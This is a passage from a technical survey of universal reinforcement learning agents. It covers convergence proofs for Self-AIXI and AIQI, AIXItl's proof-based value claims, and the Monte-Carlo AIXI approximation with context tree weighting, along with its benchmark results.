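For any fixed $l$, the right side tends to 0 as $\beta$ does. Without exploration, $\tau$ is 0 and the bound is useless.

### The chain of one-step gaps

Accurate estimates of $Q^\pi_\mu$ only tell the agent which single change of action would help. To get from there to optimal behaviour, Kim and Lee define two gaps:

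$$\delta_1(h) = \max_a Q^\pi_\mu(h,a) - V^\pi_\mu(h), \qquad \delta_\infty(h) = V^*_\mu(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h).$$

The one-step gap $\delta_1$ is what the agent could gain by choosing one better action and then following its own policy. The total gap $\delta_\infty$ is what it could gain by behaving optimally forever.

Let $a^*$ now be an optimal action at $h$, and insert the agent's own value for that action:

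$$\delta_\infty(h) = \bigl[Q^*_\mu(h,a^*) - Q^\pi_\mu(h,a^*)\bigr] + \bigl[Q^\pi_\mu(h,a^*) - V^\pi_\mu(h)\bigr].$$

The second bracket is at most $\delta_1(h)$. In the first bracket both terms contain the same immediate reward, which cancels. What remains is the discounted total gap one step later, and so

$$\delta_\infty(h) \;\le\; \delta_1(h) + \gamma \sum_e \mu(e \mid ha^*)\,\delta_\infty(ha^*e).$$

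(Kim and Lee use the action for which $Q^*_\mu$ and $Q^\pi_\mu$ differ most, which gives the same inequality.) Applying it $L$ times, and using the fact that no gap exceeds 1, we get

$$\delta_\infty(h_{<t}) \;\le\; \gamma^L + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \gamma^l\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_\mu\bigl[\delta_1(h_{<t+l}) \,\big|\, h_{<t}\bigr].$$

We can read this as following the path of an optimal policy $\pi^*$ and recording, at each point, the discounted amount the agent could gain by changing one action there.

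An earlier argument, for a known environment, also bounded a policy's shortfall by adding up losses, but it measured the loss from each choice assuming optimal play afterwards, and it added the losses along the agent's own histories. This proof measures each loss assuming the agent's own later behaviour, which the agent can learn from experience. However, it adds the losses along the histories of an optimal policy, which the agent may rarely produce. The proof therefore needs accurate estimates along paths that another policy chooses, so exploration replaces the off-policy condition.

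If every estimate at a history is off by at most $x$, the action with the highest estimate is at most $2x$ worse than the best one. Kim and Lee allow another $2\tau$ for the random actions. Inserting these bounds into the chain gives

$$\delta_\infty(h_{<t}) \;<\; \gamma^L + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \gamma^l \left[4\beta\left(\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\tau}\right)^{l+1} + 2\tau\right].$$

If we first choose $L$ so that $\gamma^L$ is small, and then wait until $\beta$ is small enough for that $L$, the remaining error is at most $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any $\tau$ below 0.005 is enough. Exploring Self-AIXI is therefore strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, meaning that its value on its own history eventually stays within about $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. This result does not need the off-policy condition, and its only assumption about the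 agent's beliefs is the grain of truth.

Kim and Lee also recover a version of the comparison with AIXI. On the exploring agent's own history, its value under $\xi$ eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's value $V^*_\xi$. The proof averages the agent's shortfalls over the environments, as in the proof of Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies.

Like other forms of asymptotic optimality, this guarantee does not protect the agent from traps. If taking action $\beta$ once makes all later rewards 0, an agent with two actions and $\tau = 0.001$ takes $\beta$ by chance after 2,000 steps on average, even if it knows about the trap.

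### An agent without a model of its environment

Self-AIXI still uses $\xi$ to predict percepts. Kim and Lee's second agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), predicts its own return directly from the history and the next action, without an environment model or a policy model. Such methods are called model-free, and Kim and Lee describe AIQI as the first model-free agent proven to be asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal in general environments.

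AIQI predicts the return over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels:

$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}, \qquad z_t = \frac{\lfloor M R_{t,H} \rfloor}{M}.$$

With $M = 1{,}000$, a return of 0.6237 becomes 0.623. For each action, a Bayesian mixture $\psi$ over return-predictors gives a probability to each level. AIQI estimates the action's value by the average level,

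$$\hat Q(h,a) = \sum_z z\,\psi(z \mid ha),$$

and takes the action with the highest estimate, again with exploration rate $\tau$. There is no simulation of the future anywhere in this calculation.

An agent receives a percept immediately after its action, but it can compute the return $z_t$ only after $H$ rewards. With $H = 66$, the 65 most recent returns are incomplete at every step. A sequence predictor that needs a return after every action would therefore have gaps in the most recent part of the history.

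Kim and Lee solve this by writing a return into the history only once every $N$ steps, with $N \ge H$. At step $t$, AIQI uses a copy of the history that contains the returns of steps $t-N$, $t-2N$ and so on. The latest of these returns depends on rewards only up to step $t-N+H-1$, which is before $t$. Because the steps whose returns are included shift as $t$ advances, the agent needs $N$ such copies, each with its own predictor, and uses each pair once every $N$ steps. The predictors treat actions and percepts as inputs, so only returns change the weights of their hypotheses.

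Suppose $H = 66$ and $N = 104$. At step 1,000, the relevant copy contains the returns of steps 64, 168, 272 and so on up to 896. The last of these returns covers the rewards from step 896 to step 961, all of which the agent has received with 38 steps to spare.

The proof requires these spare steps because the chain of one-step gaps relies on accurate estimates at hypothetical histories up to $L-1$ steps ahead, and the returns in those histories must not depend on hypothetical rewards. For an estimate at step 1,038, the latest return in the copy is that of step 934, which covers the rewards up to step 999. At step 1,039, the latest return would include a reward that the agent has not yet received. In general, the estimates can be at most $N-H$ steps ahead, so $L = N-H+1$, and $N = H$ would allow no lookahead.

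The rest of the argument is the same as for Self-AIXI, with two more sources of error. Rounding changes each value by less than $1/M$, and ignoring rewards after $H$ steps changes it by at most $\gamma^H$. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, Kim and Lee give these conditions:

| Parameter | Condition | $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate $\tau$ | at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | at most 0.001 | at most 0.0001 |
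| Return levels $M$ | at least $10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | at least 1,000 | at least 10,000 |
| Return horizon $H$ | $\gamma^H \le \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | 66 | 917 |
| Period $N$ | at least $H + \log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | at least 104 | at least 1,307 |

The conditions divide the tolerance into five equal parts. In the column for $\gamma = 0.9$, exploration, rounding, the cut-off return and the end of the chain each contribute at most 0.02 to the total gap. The last 0.02 is for errors in the learned predictions. (The proof would also work with a period of 103, because the stated condition leaves one step unused.)

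That last part determines how long the agent must learn. With two actions and the values in the table for $\gamma = 0.9$, the proof requires a total variation distance below about $5 \times 10^{-130}$, because each step of a 39-step chain contributes a factor of $|\mathcal{A}|/\tau = 2{,}000$. Merging guarantees that the distance eventually falls below any positive number, but not by any particular time. The theorem therefore establishes what AIQI does in the limit but gives no useful estimate of how fast it learns.

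AIQI also needs a grain of truth. Each of its $N$ predictors must give positive weight to the true distribution of returns, which depends on AIQI's own policy and hence on the predictors themselves. Reflective oracles supply a suitable class of return-predictors if the agent may break ties at random.

Under these conditions, AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal. Its value also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal value for any prior that gives positive weight to every environment in the class, although AIQI never uses such a prior. The earlier theorem that deterministic policies cannot be strongly optimal does not apply because AIQI explores at random.

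Kim and Lee extend the theorem to games with several AIQI agents. Suppose each agent has a grain of truth for the environment formed by the rules and the other players, and its parameters meet the conditions for $\varepsilon/2$. Then, with probability 1, play eventually reaches an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium and stays there. The results also hold for other discounts if, from some step on, each weight is at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the previous weight. They do not cover power discounting, where the effective horizon keeps growing, so no fixed $H$ is enough.

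### Learning from another policy's history

If some policy is self-optimizing on the histories generated by another policy, then AIXI is too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI lacks this property, even if one allows a shortfall of $\varepsilon$.

Their counterexample consists of short episodes. In its simplest form, each episode has two steps and two actions, and the only reward comes at the end:

| First action | Second action | Reward | How often the old policy does this |
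|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | 1 | 5% |
| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | 0 | 45% |
| $\beta$ | either | 0.2 | 50% |

The best policy always takes $\alpha$. Suppose AIQI learns from the old policy's record. After a first $\alpha$, the old policy took a second $\alpha$ only one time in ten, so the average reward was 0.1. After a first $\beta$, the average reward was 0.2. AIQI learns these averages correctly and starts each episode with $\beta$. With $\gamma = 1/2$, AIQI's value at the start of an episode is about 0.07, while the optimal value is 1/3.

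AIQI would choose well at the second step, because after a first $\alpha$ the record clearly shows that another $\alpha$ brings 1. But when AIQI estimates values for the first step, it assumes that the old policy will make the second choice. AIXI, knowing the environment, would plan both choices together and take $\alpha$ twice.

AIQI stops making this mistake if it produces the history itself. It occasionally takes $\alpha$ first by chance, almost always follows it with another $\alpha$, and gets reward 1. The average return after a first $\alpha$ then rises well above 0.2, and AIQI switches to taking $\alpha$ first. A method that evaluates the policy in its record and improves on it by one step needs a record that includes its earlier improvements.

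Self-AIXI has the same weakness if its class contains the old policy, since $\zeta$ then learns to predict the old policy's actions. Catt and colleagues nevertheless prove that Self-AIXI is self-optimizing under the extra assumption that, at every history, the value of $\zeta$ under $\xi$ is almost as high as that of the policies that become optimal. This assumption fails in the two-step episodes, because the old policy earns 0.15 per episode on average and the optimal policy earns 1. Catt and colleagues have not yet found interesting classes of environments and policies for which all their assumptions hold.

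## Value estimates that finish in finite time

Self-AIXI and AIQI need a reflective oracle, and the limit-computable version of AIXI never indicates that its current proposal is final. An agent with a deadline needs a program that stops. One option is to keep the universal mixture $\xi$ and rely only on statements about value that the agent can prove. Another is to replace $\xi$ with a mixture small enough to compute.

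### AIXItl

Hutter took the first option in 2000, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. His agent AIXItl considers programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ computation steps per decision. Each program reads the history and outputs an action and a number $w$. The number is a claim that the program, if it stays in control, has a value of at least $w$ under $\xi$. AIXItl then works as follows:

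1. Before its first action, it searches all proofs of up to $l_P$ bits. It admits a program only if one of them shows that the program never overrates itself, at any history.
2. At each decision, it runs every admitted program for $t$ steps. A program that has not finished by then gets the claim 0 and an arbitrary action.
3. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

If three admitted programs output value estimates of 0.3, 0.55 and 0, the agent follows the second because its estimate is highest. A program that always outputs 1 would always have the highest estimate, but no sound proof can show that it never overestimates its own value.

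Proofs also let a fast program take slow hypotheses into account. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives the example of computing the digits of $\pi$, where a short program may be slow and a longer one fast. The mixture gives the short program more weight, but if a proof shows that the two are equivalent, an agent can run the fast one and still count the weight of the short one.

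According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the search for proofs takes time of order $l_P^2\, 2^{l_P}$, and each decision takes time of order $2^l\, t$. With $l = 100$ and $t = 10^6$, a decision takes about $10^{36}$ steps, which would take 40 billion years on a computer that carries out $10^{18}$ steps per second. The proof search takes even longer, because a proof about a program has to describe the program and is therefore usually longer than the program itself. For $l_P = 1{,}000$, the search takes about $10^{307}$ steps.

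*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length. The theorem behind this statement is narrower. It shows that AIXItl's claimed value at each history is at least as high as that of any program within those limits that has a short enough proof. Programs without such a proof are excluded, however well they act. If no included program has a claimed value above 0, AIXItl satisfies the theorem whatever actions it takes.

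A high claim does not guarantee a high value either, because AIXItl may change programs at every step. Suppose program $p$ truthfully claims 0.5 because it has a two-step plan. After the first step, $p$ cautiously claims 0, which is allowed because it is not an overestimate. Another program truthfully claims 0.1, so the agent switches to it and abandons the plan. A stronger admission rule would prevent this. It would require a proof that each claim is covered by the next reward and the program's own next claim:

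$$w(h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\bigl(\gamma_t r + \Gamma_{t+1}\, w(hae)\bigr),$$

where $a$ is the program's action. The agent would then switch only to a program whose claim is at least as high as the current program's next claim, so its value would never be below the highest claim.

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* proposes a different standard for agents with limited resources. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best one its machine can run in its environment. AIXItl does not meet this standard, because it takes about $2^l$ times as long as the programs it competes with.

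### A mixture that a computer can evaluate exactly

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, took the second option and presented their agent as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, writes the history as a string of bits. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. A tree might use only the last bit after a 0, but the last three bits after a 1. Each leaf of the tree stands for one such context and has its own probability that the next bit is 1. If a context has occurred with $a$ zeros and $b$ ones after it, the estimate of this probability is

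$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}.$$

A tree whose description takes $c$ bits has prior weight $2^{-c}$, so simpler trees count for more, as in $\xi$.

There are 458,330 trees of depth at most 5, and the number roughly squares with each further level. An algorithm called context tree weighting (CTW) averages over all of them without listing them. It keeps counts for every context $n$ and computes

$$P(n) = \tfrac12\, P_{\text{counts}}(n) + \tfrac12\, P(n0)\,P(n1),$$

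where $P_{\text{counts}}(n)$ is the probability of the bits seen in context $n$ if the tree stops there, and $n0$ and $n1$ are the contexts that are one bit longer. At the maximum depth $D$, only the counts matter. A new bit changes only the contexts along one path, so an update takes time proportional to $D$.

In an example with $D = 1$, the bits are 010101010, and the first is the initial context. A tree that ignores the context gives the other eight bits probability 0.0011, while one that uses the previous bit gives them 0.075. The second tree therefore has 98.6% of the weight, and the mixture predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability 0.89.

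The agent of Veness and colleagues uses a separate mixture for each bit of the percept. Action bits can be part of a context but never change the counts, so actions are inputs here, as they are in $\xi$. The mixture is a measure, and a program can compute all its predictions exactly as fractions. If the agent looks ahead a fixed number of steps, a program could therefore compute exact values and detect ties.

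### Values from sampled futures

The exact calculation is still too slow. In the largest test by Veness and colleagues, a version of the video game Pacman, looking four steps ahead produces $2^{104} \approx 2 \times 10^{31}$ branches. The agent therefore samples possible futures from its mixture and averages their returns.

For a fixed policy, sampling gives an error bound after a known amount of computation. If returns lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average of 500 independent samples is within 0.061 of the policy's value under the mixture with probability at least 95%. Reducing the error bound to 0.01 at the same confidence requires about 18,400 samples. These sample counts don't depend on the number of possible percepts.

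But the agent wants the value of the best policy, which it does not know. Its search method, ρUCT, builds a tree of histories and improves its choices as it samples. At a history $h$ in the tree with $m$ steps to go, it tries the action with the highest

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average return so far after action $a$, $T$ counts visits, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried. When a simulation leaves the tree, the search picks the remaining actions at random. The agent also updates its mixture along each simulated future, so the value estimates can reflect the useful information an action would bring.

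Veness and colleagues show that the estimates converge to the optimal $m$-step values as the number of simulations grows. The Hoeffding bound does not apply, because the search changes its policy between samples. The agent can stop searching and act at any time, but without a guarantee on the error in its current estimates.

### Which guarantees survive

In a class this small, the true environment $\mu$ will often be missing. Veness and colleagues prove a version of Solomonoff's error bound that allows for this. Over $n$ steps, the expected squared prediction errors add up to at most

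$$\min_\rho \left\{ \ln\frac{1}{w_\rho} + D_n(\mu \,\|\, \rho) \right\},$$

where $\rho$ ranges over the hypotheses and $D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)$ is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that $\mu$ and $\rho$ give to the first $n$ percepts. If $\mu$ is in the class, the second term is 0 for $\rho = \mu$, which gives the usual bound. If the second term grows more slowly than $n$ for some hypothesis, the average error still tends to 0.

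The second case applies even when a suffix tree describes the environment perfectly. The trees in the mixture have to estimate the true tree's fixed probabilities, which adds about $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ to the bound for each leaf. The average error then falls at a rate of $(\log n)/n$.

Merging of opinions no longer holds. Suppose a certain context keeps recurring and a 1 follows it with probability 0.7. Under the true distribution, the long-run frequency of 1s in this context is exactly 0.7 with probability 1. The mixture spreads its probability over all frequencies, so it gives this event probability 0. The total variation distance between the two distributions therefore stays at 1, even though the mixture's probability of a 1 in this context converges to 0.7.

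Value estimates can still become accurate if the agent looks only a fixed number of steps $H$ ahead. In the simplest case, each percept is a single reward bit, and a tree with $J$ leaves and a description of $c$ bits generates it. For every policy, the theorem of Veness and colleagues then bounds the expected squared value errors over a lifetime of $b \ge J$ steps by

$$2H^3\left[c + J\left(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{b}{J} + 1\right)\right].$$

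Values here are undiscounted sums of up to $H$ rewards. With $H = 4$, $J = 4$ and $c = 7$, the bound on the average squared error is 0.43 for a lifetime of 10,000 steps and 0.006 for a million. These bounds correspond to typical errors of 0.66 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Both kinds of accuracy can fail if the environment depends on older history than the trees use. In one of the tests, each step takes three bits and the trees use the last 32 bits, or about ten steps. Suppose a signal appears, and twelve steps later the agent gets reward 1 if its action matches the signal. Unless the agent's own actions happen to carry the signal forward, every tree ends up predicting that each action succeeds half the time. The agent then expects 1/2 in every trial, although the history determines whether the true value of its choice is 0 or 1. More experience does not reduce this error, and the error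 bound grows in proportion to the number of trials.

Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent's average reward approaches the optimum in stationary environments where what happens next depends only on the last $n$ steps and every possible situation can recur. They acknowledge that the argument is not completely rigorous, because Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies requires a countable class and theirs is uncountable. The theorem also assumes that the agent plans for the rest of its life. The agent they ran looks only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few for it to gain much from exploring, so they make it act at random some of the time.

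### The original tests

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems. In Tiger, the agent faces two doors, one with gold behind it (reward 10) and one with a tiger (reward −100). Listening has a reward of −1 and correctly indicates which door hides the tiger with probability 0.85. In Extended Tiger, the agent can listen only while seated and has to stand up before it can open a door, and the reward for the gold is 30. In the 4 × 4 grid, the agent looks for a rewarding corner, but its observations never reveal where it is. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always plays rock again after winning with it.

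The agent learned while exploring, then acted for 5,000 steps without exploration. It did at least as well as two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever they could be compared. The table gives the resources it needed for near-optimal play on a 2010 workstation. The last column is for a simpler planner that uses the same mixture but compares only the next actions and assumes random behaviour afterwards.

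| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Time per action | Average reward | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 4 maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
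| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The two planners differ greatly only in Extended Tiger, where standing up is pointless for an agent that expects to act at random afterwards. Veness and colleagues conclude that most of their problems test the learned model more than multi-step planning.

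Tiger also shows that an agent can do well in an environment outside its model class. The next sound depends on everything heard since the last door was opened, so no tree of fixed depth describes the problem exactly. But a few sounds are enough to choose a door, and the trees can use about the last eight steps.

The ninth problem was Pacman with limited vision, which has about $10^{60}$ states and no known optimal policy. The trees use fewer than four steps of the game's history. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues do not expect their agent to handle real images or audio.

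### Testing Self-AIXI and AIQI

Catt and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with a version that predicts its own actions. Both use tree search with 500 simulations. In the self-predicting version, a second CTW mixture learns which actions the search chooses, and its predictions replace the random actions at the end of each simulation. Veness and colleagues had already tried this change and found it improved the search. Each agent ran once on each problem for 10,000 steps, and the table gives its average reward over the last 2,000.

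| Problem | MC-AIXI | Self-predicting version |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Catt and colleagues count the first three as wins for self-prediction and the last two as draws. (The poker rewards appear to be shifted up by 2 to avoid negative numbers. Optimal play earns 1/18 per round, so both agents were probably losing slightly.) The size of the advantage is uncertain because there was only one run and no error bars. The exploration schedule may also have hurt the standard agent. It allowed about 200 random actions in the whole run, while the schedule Veness and colleagues used for the grid would have allowed about 5,700. With more experience, the standard agent had reached 0.24 on the grid too.

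The experiment is weak evidence for the theory of Self-AIXI, because self-prediction here guides a search instead of replacing it. The grain of truth condition also fails, because the agent's choices depend on counts from its entire history, and no tree of fixed depth can represent such a policy.

Kim and Lee introduced AIQI-CTW in 2026, a version of AIQI that uses CTW to predict returns and needs no search. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs each, and report that AIQI-CTW did better on all three under a restricted computing budget. AIQI-CTW decides much faster, so they ran it for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for 10,000. They also gave MC-AIXI-CTW 200 simulations per action, and 40 on the grid, instead of the original 500. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

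The convergence theorem for AIQI does not cover this program, because the proof requires the period to be longer than the return horizon and Kim and Lee set the two equal. They think only the proof needs the extra steps. The trees also cannot represent the agent's changing policy, which affects its returns.

All these problems let the agent start again after a mistake, so they cannot show how it would handle a trap. They also do not test the exploration that AIXI derives from its own beliefs, because every agent explored by acting at random. The comparisons measure reward, and an agent can earn the maximum with badly wrong value estimates if it ranks the actions correctly. Most of these problems would allow a direct test of the estimates, because their rules are known and a program can calculate the true value of a fixed policy.
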